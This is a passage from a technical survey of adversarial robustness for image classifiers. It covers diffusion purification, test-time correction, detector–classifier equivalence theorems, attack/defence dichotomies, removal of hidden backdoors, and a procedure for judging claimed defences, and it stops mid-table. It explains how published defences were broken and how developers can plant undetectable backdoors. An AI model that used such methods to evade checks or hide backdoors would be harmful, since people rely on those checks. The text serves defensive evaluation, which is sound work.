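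Randomness also gives the adversary more chances, because an altered image that fails on one draw may succeed on the next. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested one diffusion purifier and found that only 14.1 percent of images were classified correctly at all 100 PGD iterations. Some of the errors may have been unlucky draws, but an adversary who can keep trying benefits from those too. The attack took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

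### Purification in 2026

Tests of new purifiers vary in strength. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with 20 random runs per iteration, but where full gradients are too demanding to compute, it falls back on the adjoint method, whose gradients it acknowledges are inexact. *TARO* (2026) tests purifiers against DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues published in 2025. DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes that a diffusion model treats as natural and so tends to leave in place. It reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0 percent accuracy. The changes do not have to stay within an $\ell_p$ budget, so the result does not replace the 46 percent figure, but it undermines the claim that purification works against any attack. *TARO* reports that its own purifier, which optimises the image during purification, is much more robust to DiffBreak. Earlier purifiers also did well in their developers' tests,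 so this result needs confirmation from an independent attack.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the old estimate of DiffPure's robustness. It reports 76.6 percent robust accuracy for a randomised network, compared with 71.3 percent for DiffPure. Both figures come from the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Lee and Kim had shown three years earlier that AutoAttack greatly overestimates DiffPure's robustness, so the comparison is a poor guide to which defence is stronger.

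### Adapting at test time

Other defences adjust the model or the input at prediction time. The correct label is unknown then, so they need an objective that doesn't use it. For example, the operator can make several altered copies of the image, measure how consistently the network represents them, and change the image slightly to make the representations agree better. After a few updates, the network classifies the result. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, ten updates and a final prediction take about 31 times as much as one ordinary prediction, not counting the extra computation for the copies. Clean images go through the same updates, and Morimoto and colleagues note that one method of this kind notably reduces clean accuracy.

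Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined a range of these defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They found that the defences required more computation at inference but did not significantly improve on static models.

Lee and Kim's results for two such defences agree with this. SODEF passes a network's features through a differential equation that pulls them towards stable points. It appeared to raise the underlying network's robust accuracy from 53.7 to 57.8 percent when attacks used adjoint gradients, but attacks using direct backpropagation reduced accuracy to 49.3 percent, lower than without the defence. DISCO predicts each pixel afresh from its surroundings, and its robust accuracy fell from 47.2 percent under BPDA to zero under direct backpropagation.

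### Attacking the input again

Morimoto and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, so a small change may move it back.

1. A detector flags the input.
2. The operator computes the gradient of the loss for the label the network now gives.
3. The operator moves the image in the direction that makes this label less likely, until the label changes.
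4. The system returns the new label.

In the two-feature model with weights $(2, -1)$, an attack moved $(0.6, 0.3)$ to $(0.25, 0.65)$, where the score is $-0.15$. Raising the first feature and lowering the second by 0.06 each gives a score of 0.03 and restores the correct label. Correcting an input to a deep network takes a few gradient steps, or one gradient and a search along its direction. The detector runs on every input, but only flagged inputs need this extra computation.

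The method recovered the original label for at least 91 percent of adversarial examples in every test with untargeted attacks. The tests covered seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The push could restore the label without reversing the attack's changes to the input. For one attack that changes a few pixels at a time, the push was almost perpendicular to the attack's direction, yet the method still recovered 91 percent of labels on CIFAR-10.

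These attacks were easy to undo, however. On CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient attack changed images by an average $\ell_2$ distance of only 0.27, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74. An adversary who used the rest of the budget could push an image deeper into the wrong class, where the nearest boundary may lead to a third class. Targeted attacks show this effect. When a one-step attack targeted the network's fifth most likely class, the method recovered only 12 percent of CIFAR-10 labels, though that attack's changes were far larger than 8/255 permits. With the iterative attack, which made small changes, the method still recovered about 85 percent.

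The method also turns false alarms into errors, because if the detector flags a clean image that the network had labelled correctly, the operator changes the image until its label is wrong. Morimoto and colleagues combined the method with a detector that measures how easily an attack can change an input's label. With one setting on CIFAR-10, the system correctly labelled 89 percent of attacked images but only 87 percent of clean ones. With another, it correctly labelled 74 percent of attacked images and 96 percent of clean ones.

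An adversary can cause such false alarms deliberately. Suppose the detector in the two-feature example flags scores between $-0.2$ and 0.2. Changing each feature by 0.24 moves the original input to $(0.36, 0.54)$, where the score is 0.18. The classifier is still right, but the detector flags the input and the correction makes the label wrong. Without the correction, the adversary would have needed a change of more than 0.3. Morimoto and colleagues did not test an adversary who knew about the correction.

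### The case for computing after the input arrives

Correcting inputs may still be a sound idea despite the poor record of these methods. A fixed model has to be right at every point the adversary might choose, while an operator who waits for the input to arrive has to handle only that one and can use far more computation on it. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that this can be an advantage, though for specially constructed tasks and not for image classification.

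An adversary who knows the correction procedure can run it before submitting an input. If the procedure is deterministic and the adversary has enough compute to simulate it, the system is equivalent to a slower fixed model. The defender can gain an advantage only from random numbers drawn after the input arrives, or from computation that the adversary cannot match.

DiffPure relies on both, but it demands more computation from the operator, who must purify every input, than from the adversary, who needs to process only the images worth attacking. At 10.56 seconds per image, a service with a million inputs a day would need about 122 graphics processors running continuously, compared with one without purification. Purifying only flagged inputs would take much less computation, but any attack the detector missed would go uncorrected.

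## What success at one task implies about the others

Many researchers have turned to detection because it seemed easier than robust classification. Tramèr proved that anyone with a good detector for small perturbations can turn it into an equally good robust classifier for perturbations up to half that size, given enough computation for each input. Other theorems limit both sides' computing power but not how far the adversary may change an input.

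### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an input $x$ with label $y$. This means it accepts $x$ and labels it $y$, and for every altered input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either labels it $y$ or rejects it. Tramèr builds a classifier from this detector that never rejects.

1. Run the detector on the incoming input $\hat x$. If it accepts, return its label.
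2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

This classifier is right on every $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search will find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

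$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \leq \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the detector must label $x'$ as $y$ too. The classifier's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ is therefore at least the detector's robust accuracy with detection at $\varepsilon$. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high, since it copies the detector's answer on every clean input the detector accepts.

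The two-feature model with weights $(2, -1)$ illustrates the search. Suppose a detector rejects every input with a score between $-0.6$ and 0.6. The input $(0.6, 0.3)$ has a score of 0.9, and a budget of 0.48 lets the adversary lower it only as far as $-0.54$, which the detector rejects, so the detector is robust on this input. With half the budget, 0.24, the adversary can reach $(0.36, 0.54)$, which has a score of 0.18 and is also rejected. The classifier then searches within 0.24 of that point, where scores run from $-0.54$ to 0.9. The detector accepts only the inputs there with scores of 0.6 or more, all of which have the correct label.

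### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$. As in the example with 26 features, the detector copies the classifier's label for $\hat x$ but rejects $\hat x$ if the classifier gives any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it a different label. If the classifier is robust on $x$, it gives every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ the label $y$, so the detector accepts $x$ and labels it correctly.

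Suppose the detector accepts some $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gives it a wrong label $\hat y$. Then the classifier must assign $\hat y$ to every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. But the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to label it both $y$ and $\hat y$, which is impossible. The detector therefore never accepts an input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gives it a wrong label.

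In exchange, the detector's clean accuracy may drop to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects clean inputs that lie too close to a boundary. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof requires midpoints, which some metrics lack. For example, if inputs are strings of bits and distance is the number of flipped bits, two strings that differ by one bit have no midpoint. With a budget of 1, half the budget allows no change, so any accurate classifier counts as robust, and the detector built from it never rejects anything.

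Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. A sender who repeats each bit three times transmits either 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a word that is neither of these, such as 011, and knows there was an error. To correct it, the receiver chooses the nearer of the two valid words, which works only if a single bit flipped. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's theorem, clean inputs correspond to the valid words, and searching for a nearby accepted input corresponds to choosing the nearest valid word.

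### What the construction preserves

The search makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector robust at 8/255, it covers every image within 4/255, up to $9^{3072}$ (about $10^{2931}$) of them. Using gradients to look for an accepted image among them may fail, just as an attack may.

The construction needs no extra training data, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and adds computation only when an input arrives. Any limit on robust classifiers that holds regardless of computing power therefore also applies to detectors, at twice the budget. For example, Tsipras and colleagues' limit of 19 percent robust accuracy for classifiers with 99 percent clean accuracy applies to detectors once the budget is four times the weak features' mean instead of twice. (Tramèr halves the budget in his text, but his theorem doubles it.) Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness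 takes more training data carries over to detectors in the same way. Results showing that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not carry over, because the construction itself may take impossibly long to run.

The argument also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Sticking a patch on part of a picture does not meet this requirement if the size of the change is measured by the number of adjacent pixels altered. Two small patches in opposite corners are each a small change, but together they do not form one patch of twice the size.

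On CIFAR-10, the best network Tramèr found that used no external data had 79 percent robust accuracy at 4/255. By the converse, it can be turned into a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 8/255. The best networks of the time without external data scored about 66 percent at 8/255, so the option to reject inputs would add about 13 percentage points if someone could make such a detector fast.

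### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to test whether a detector's reported results are believable. If a paper reports 90 percent robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the theorem implies a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, which would have been 11 points above the best known. The detection result alone may not attract much attention, because few detectors have withstood attacks long enough to serve as a comparison.

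He applied the test to 14 published detectors. For papers that gave only error rates, he subtracted the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100 percent. This may subtract the same image twice, so his figures may understate what the papers claimed. The table gives his results for six CIFAR-10 detectors, by the teams of Miller, Raghuram, Li, Lee, Feinman and Roth.

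| Detector | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | $\ell_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | $\ell_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Li | $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Lee | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feinman | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The first row implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30 percent. Tramèr concludes that 12 of the 14 detectors imply classifiers far beyond the state of the art, although for three of the 12, including Feinman's, the excess was only two to seven points, which better training could plausibly have achieved. The results for the other nine are hard to believe. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification, and most had tested only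 fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

Raghuram's team tested attacks aimed at their detector, but on MNIST they allowed an $\ell_2$ budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An adversary could therefore often replace an image of a 4 with a real image of a 9, which no detector could recognise as an attack. Yet the reported error rates imply at least 74 percent robust accuracy with detection.

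An implied breakthrough is suspicious only if extra computation at prediction time cannot easily make a classifier more robust. Tramèr gives two reasons to think it cannot. Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning needs more data holds however much computing power the learner has, and adversarial training already reaches 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it needs more data. Generated images have since weakened this argument, because they let designers turn computation into training data. But that computation happens before training ends, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to gain its advantage at prediction time, by searching around a single input.

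The comparison has to use current results. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model now has 73.7 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector that claimed much more than that at 16/255 would imply a new record for robust classification. A detector that claims less may still be much weaker than reported, because the comparison doesn't involve attacking it. The verifier from *Learning to Verify*, with at most 42 percent at 8/255, passes this test easily, but it is far below the 79 percent that a slow detector could reach.

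### Certified detectors

The figures reported for certified methods are proven, so overstatement is not a concern. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both for CIFAR-10. The classifier had 39 percent certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the detector had 37 percent at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33 percent at 8/255 and the detector had 32 percent at 16/255.

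A certificate also makes the converse practical, because the operator can try to certify each incoming input at half the budget and reject it if the attempt fails, without searching through neighbouring images. By the midpoint argument, this turns Zhang's classifier into a detector that scores at least 39 percent at 8/255, and the purpose-built detector did no better on this measure. The match rests on only two pairs of numbers, from one classifier and one detector. Tramèr also notes that an implied record would be less suspicious for certified methods, where unlimited computation clearly helps, since one could certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed image.

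### Any input, but limited computing power

Tramèr's theorem does not cover spammers and malware writers, because their inputs need not stay close to any original. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker submit any input and limits only how much computation each side can do. The attacker must make the defender err with inputs that the defender cannot tell from ordinary ones. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, because the attacker can cause errors with bizarre inputs or avoid detection with ordinary ones.

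They prove a trichotomy: for every classification task that a learner of limited size can learn, at least one of three things exists.

- A transferable attack is a single procedure for producing inputs that fools every defender within the computing limit and goes unnoticed by all of them. The attacker doesn't see the defender's model.
- An adversarial defence is a published model with a rule for flagging inputs. Every attacker within the limit either fails to cause many errors or gives the attack away.
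- A watermark is a hidden backdoor that lets the model's owner prove ownership. The owner keeps secret inputs on which anyone who copied the model will err, although someone who trained a model independently could answer them correctly.

The watermark belongs on the list because a method that removes every watermark must detect or correct the secret inputs, as a defence must.

Gluch and colleagues, a different team with the same first author, showed in 2026 that the third possibility is unnecessary. Their dichotomy can be stated in terms of $T$, the computation needed to learn the task in the ordinary way. Ignoring constants and logarithms, there is either a transferable attack that takes $T^2$ computation and fools every defender limited to $T$, or a defence that takes $T^2$ and withstands every attacker limited to $T$. (This result comes from the 2026 version of the paper. The 2025 versions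 had a different title, on mitigation and detection, and other headline results.)

One example uses public-key encryption to show how an attack can fool every efficient defender. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. Each ordinary input contains a bit in plain text and the same bit encrypted, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model that reads the plain bit is always right on these inputs. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes another random bit beside it in plain text. No efficient defender can read the encrypted bit or notice that the two may differ, so every efficient defender is wrong about half the time.

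In another example, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. Suppose the training examples show that 412 has label 0 and 431 has label 1, with no examples in between. The defender flags the numbers from 413 to 430 and can label all the others correctly, so any errors are on flagged inputs. Głuch and colleagues had already proved that such defences exist whenever the possible labelling rules come from a sufficiently simple family, but deep networks are far too flexible for that result to be useful.

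Nobody has shown which case classifying photographs belongs to. In the encryption example, the correct label depends on information that no defender can read, whereas people can label photographs by looking at them. Głuch and colleagues also proved that if an attacker with no more computing power than the defenders has a transferable attack, the task must contain a form of cryptographic hardness. Image attacks that transfer between networks are much weaker than the attacks in that proof, because they need to fool only some models and a detector may notice them.

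### The game behind the dichotomy

If there is no transferable attack, then for each attack there is a defender who withstands it, but possibly a different one each time. A defence has to withstand all attacks, so its existence does not immediately follow. The difference is whether the attacker or the defender moves last, and Gluch and colleagues resolve it with a zero-sum game.

The attacker chooses a program that produces an input, and the defender chooses a program that returns a label and possibly a flag. The defender's score is a weighted sum of the probability of a correct label and the difference between the flag rates on the attacker's inputs and on ordinary ones. If both sides may choose at random among their programs, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that it makes no difference who commits first. Lipton and Young later proved that each side can do nearly as well with a mixture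 of only a few programs. If each program has size $T$, about $T$ of them are enough, so the whole mixture has size about $T^2$, which accounts for the quadratic gap.

If the defender's best guaranteed score is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender has a mixture $D$ that does well against every attacker. In that case, the designer trains an ordinary classifier $f$, publishes it, and secretly tosses a coin to choose the flagging rule. On heads, the rule flags whatever $D$ flags. On tails, it flags any input on which $D$ and $f$ disagree.

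Against any attacker, $D$ either flags inputs at an unusual rate or labels them mostly correctly. If it flags inputs at an unusual rate, the attack is detectable when the coin lands heads. If it labels them mostly correctly, there are two possibilities. Either $f$ agrees with $D$ on most inputs and so is mostly correct too, or $f$ disagrees with $D$ unusually often and the attack is detectable when the coin lands tails.

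The guarantees are weak in practice. With one choice of settings, the transferable attack makes every weaker defender wrong on at least 10 percent of inputs, while the rate of flags changes by less than one percentage point. Otherwise, there is a defence that either errs on less than 25 percent of an attacker's inputs or flags them at a rate that differs from the ordinary rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, an operator could need hundreds of millions of inputs to notice such a difference, and even then would not know which ones came from the attacker. Still, these guarantees are stronger than those from the older trichotomy argument, which allows the rate of flags to change by 80 percentage points for the same 10 percent attack.

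The guarantee also holds for only some input sizes, at least half of them in a technical sense, and the proof gives no way to find the mixture or to tell which case applies. The largest obstacle is the amount of computation required. If ordinary training takes $10^{15}$ operations, the defence could take more than $10^{30}$, which is far out of reach. Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender should use the square of the attacker's computation, but few defenders have enough computing power to do so.

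### Tasks with many correct answers

The coin-toss defence depends on each input having exactly one correct label, because otherwise $D$ and $f$ can disagree and both be right. For example, if the task is to name a prime number above 100, $D$ may output 101 and $f$ may output 103. Gluch and colleagues use this possibility to construct a generative task, one with many valid answers, on which computing after the input arrives beats every published model of limited size.

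Each input in this task is a state of a long computation, with its step number $\ell$ and a short proof that the state is genuine. A correct answer is another genuine state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps later. For an input at step 10,000, any state from step 10,100 onwards is correct. The computation has no substantial shortcuts, so reaching a late state takes many steps. Half of the inputs are encrypted so that a program can compute on them without reading them. Ordinary inputs come from very early steps, so a model can answer them with a few states stored during training.

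The attacker defeats any such model by asking it an easy question and feeding each answer back as the next question. Each correct answer moves the computation forward, so the questions eventually pass the last state that training could have reached, and the model fails. The attacker can check the answers because it encrypts the questions in a way it can reverse. It then submits an encrypted version of the question that caused the failure, which the defender can't tell from an ordinary encrypted input.

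A defender who can compute after receiving the input continues from the state the input contains. If training took $10^{12}$ steps, the attacker needs up to about two million questions to get past that point, but the defender needs only about a million more steps to answer the last one. The published model fails because the theorem limits it to far fewer than a million steps per answer. With a higher limit, it could run the same procedure.

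This task has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in computing power is somewhat less than quadratic, so the dichotomy fails for generative tasks at that gap. It is an open question whether the dichotomy holds for generative tasks at a quadratic gap, and whether it fails for classification at a gap smaller than quadratic.

The result gives little support to purification and similar defences for image classifiers. Gluch and colleagues show that in a classification task, the designer can move the extra computation into the flagging rule, which compares its own answer with the published model's. The published model and rule together are then about the same size as the active defence. Purifying an image could still take less computation or be simpler in practice, but the theorem doesn't show an advantage.

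### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The buyer of a trained model can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that a malicious developer can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would mean breaking standard encryption. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that for some tasks the buyer can remove the backdoor anyway. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

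The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add 58 and 71, the user picks a random number, say 37, and asks the program for $58 + 37 = 95$, then $71 - 37 = 34$, then $95 + 34$, which is 29 modulo 100. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result, without ever learning which inputs the program gets wrong.

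Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number, when the true values are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for $x^*$, the buyer picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The buyer runs the model on both points, fits a straight line to the two predictions, and takes the line's value at $x^*$. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad predictions. A backdoor at $x^*$ has no effect, because the buyer relies only on the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, where its accuracy is easy to test.

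Randomised smoothing does not offer this protection, because it evaluates the model only at points close to $x^*$, and a malicious developer can corrupt the model throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing average accuracy.

The method needs no new training data, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of features $n$, whereas learning a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples proportional to $n$. However, random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from $x^*$, so extending the line magnifies small errors. In the basic version, the factor can reach about $20n$, which is more than 60,000 with 3,072 features. A second version reduces this error growth if the noise in the true values is harmless, and others cover polynomials and some functions of binary inputs, including shallow decision trees.

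These results do not conflict with the link between detection and classification. The buyer cannot detect whether the model has a backdoor, but once an input arrives, the buyer can compare the model's answer with the corrected one, and a large difference shows that something is wrong with the model's answer. The guarantee requires the true labels to follow a known simple pattern, and the proofs also assume that inputs come from a known distribution. Nobody has found such a pattern for the labels of photographs, so the method can't yet repair an image classifier.

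## Judging whether a claimed defence or detector works

Unless a defence comes with a certificate, the evidence for it is that the attacks tried against it failed. Such attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so if a paper reports 80 percent, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 80. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

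Failed attacks can easily mislead because a mistake in the attack looks the same as strength in the defence. A bug in an attack raises the defence's score, so it is easier to miss than a bug in a classifier, which usually lowers accuracy. Testing with random changes can also miss failures that an adversary would search for directly. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure.

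### A procedure in five steps

Someone reviewing a paper and someone buying a product can follow the same steps.

1. Read the threat model. "90 percent accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031, against an adversary with full access" is a claim that a tester can refute. "Robust to attacks" is not.
2. Run a standard ensemble such as AutoAttack on the complete system, including any preprocessing. If accuracy collapses here, there is no need to go further.
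3. Look for signs that the attacks were too weak.
4. Write an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of this particular defence, and make a serious effort to break it.
5. Combine the attacks image by image, and count an image as robust only if the model withstood all of them.

Running the attacks requires the code and the trained model, and these are often missing or unusable. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run the published code for 211 defences. After a few hours on each, they had 46 working. The others failed mostly because they relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

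The last step can greatly change the result. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another breaks images 41 to 90. Each leaves 50 percent accuracy, but an adversary who tries both breaks 90 images and leaves 10 percent.

For a detector, the tester measures robust accuracy with detection and reports the false alarm rate at the same threshold. As a quick extra check, the tester can use Tramèr's comparison with the best classifier at half the budget. If the designer changes the system after the test, the new version needs a new adaptive attack.

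### Signs of a weak test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five results that should not occur if the attacks are strong.

| Result | Why it points to a weak attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack corrects its direction at every step, so it has probably got stuck |
| A partial-access attack beats the full-access ones | An adversary with full access can run every partial-access attack too |
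| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one did |
| An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | The adversary could replace the image with one from another class |

GraphRectify, a 2026 detector, shows the first sign, since it scored better against 100 attack steps than against one. The reported results for a classifier based on generative models show something close to the last sign. On MNIST, attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 failed to bring its accuracy to zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets the adversary turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can tell these squares apart, so this change alone should reduce accuracy to about 10 percent.

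An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step, but its success rate should level off as steps are added. If going from 100 steps to 200 still breaks more images, the attack had not finished at 100 and the accuracy reported there is too high. Levelling off is only weak evidence that the attack was strong enough, because an attack that is stuck also stops improving.

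A sign of this kind shows that an attack missed something, but the defence may still be robust. On Madry's MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy two points further than the gradient attacks did, yet the network kept 88.5 percent accuracy against the full ensemble. The absence of all five signs does not prove that a defence works, either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every way a defence can mislead an attack.

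Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct test of the attack. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack fails to find one, it is too weak to be used to evaluate the original model.

### How defences mask gradients

Most of these signs come from gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues trace it to three features of a defence's design.

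Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. The code stays constant within each range and jumps at the boundary, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which replaces the encoding with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. BPDA also works against JPEG compression. Numerical errors can make gradients useless too. One defence passed its scores through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but made the gradients unstable. Removing the two operations was enough for an attack to succeed.

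Randomness is another source, as it was in DiffPure. Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it at random. The model kept 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack, and they said it was computationally impossible to attack a larger set of random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws of the resizing and padding and reduced the accuracy to 0.0 percent, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times out of ten.

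The third source is very deep computation. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one factor per step. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to 0.00003 of its size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times. PixelDefend, an early purifier, rebuilds each image through a long chain of predictions by a generative model. Its designers considered an attack on the whole chain impractical and reported 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA, which skips the chain when computing the gradient, reduced the accuracy to 9 percent.

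A few designers have masked gradients on purpose. In the $k$-Winners-Take-All defence, each layer keeps only its largest activations, such as the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1 percent can change which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. The attack takes two million gradient computations per image, but it lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent.

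### The record of re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All were claimed to be robust to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks completely broke six of these and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55 percent accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training. Madry's network kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other had a claimed accuracy of only 16 percent at half the perturbation budget.

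A careful reader could have spotted the problem with thermometer encoding before the adaptive attack exposed it. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 under their own full-access attack, but only 67 percent on adversarial examples made from a different model. An attack with full access to the model should reduce accuracy at least as much as one without it, so this result was a sign that their own attack was weak. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 30 percent, well below the 47 percent of adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained the network on examples from their weak attack, so it never learned to resist strong ones.

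Designers responded to such results by testing more of their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. Others had chosen a loss whose highest value did not correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search would have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

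One of the thirteen was Roth's detector, which adds noise to an image and checks how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes changes. It caught existing attacks easily. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, so noise cuts the lead sharply, while an attack that looks for the smallest change stops so close to the boundary that noise flips the label. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image from another class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's, which gave it an ordinary lead. This attack reduced the detection rate at 8/255 from the claimed 71.4 percent to 17 percent. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered inputs, although it still rejected some clean images. Of the six CIFAR-10 detectors in the earlier table, only Roth's had a claim that stayed below the best classifier at half the budget, so a claim can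 pass that check and still be entirely wrong.

The thirteen defences are not a random sample, since Tramèr and colleagues looked for ones that illustrated different ideas. But they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not select for failure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that the cycle of defences being claimed and then broken is persistent, and names only adversarial training and certified methods as having withstood adaptive tests. If a new paper reports a high score for a defence of another kind, readers therefore have good reason to expect that score to fall under adaptive attack.

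### One defence from claim to verdict

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It copies each image at several resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from that class's scores, and returns the third-highest remaining score for each class. They claimed 72 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 record at the time was 73.7 percent, and it had required a very large amount of adversarial training.

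When an attack on the defence started from a blank picture and aimed for "cat", the result looked like a cat. Robust networks often behave this way, so the result also suggested that the gradients were informative and that attacks on the defence worked properly.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the defence's claimed robustness. The threat model was clear, giving the attacker full access to the model and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The researchers trained the defence with the designers' code, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 47.9 percent on CIFAR-100. The designers had reported higher figures from larger models and longer training, which they had not released.

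Two checks then showed that this test was too weak. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random numbers fixed. In Zimmermann's test, the original attack found only 60 percent of the adversarial examples that were certain to exist.

CrossMax takes a class's final score from a single layer, and a tiny change in the image can switch which layer that is. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their adaptive attack against a copy of the model that averaged the layers, and tested the resulting images on the real model. They also averaged the gradients over random draws, then added more steps, more draws and a different loss. The table gives the accuracy that remained on 100 test images.

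| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
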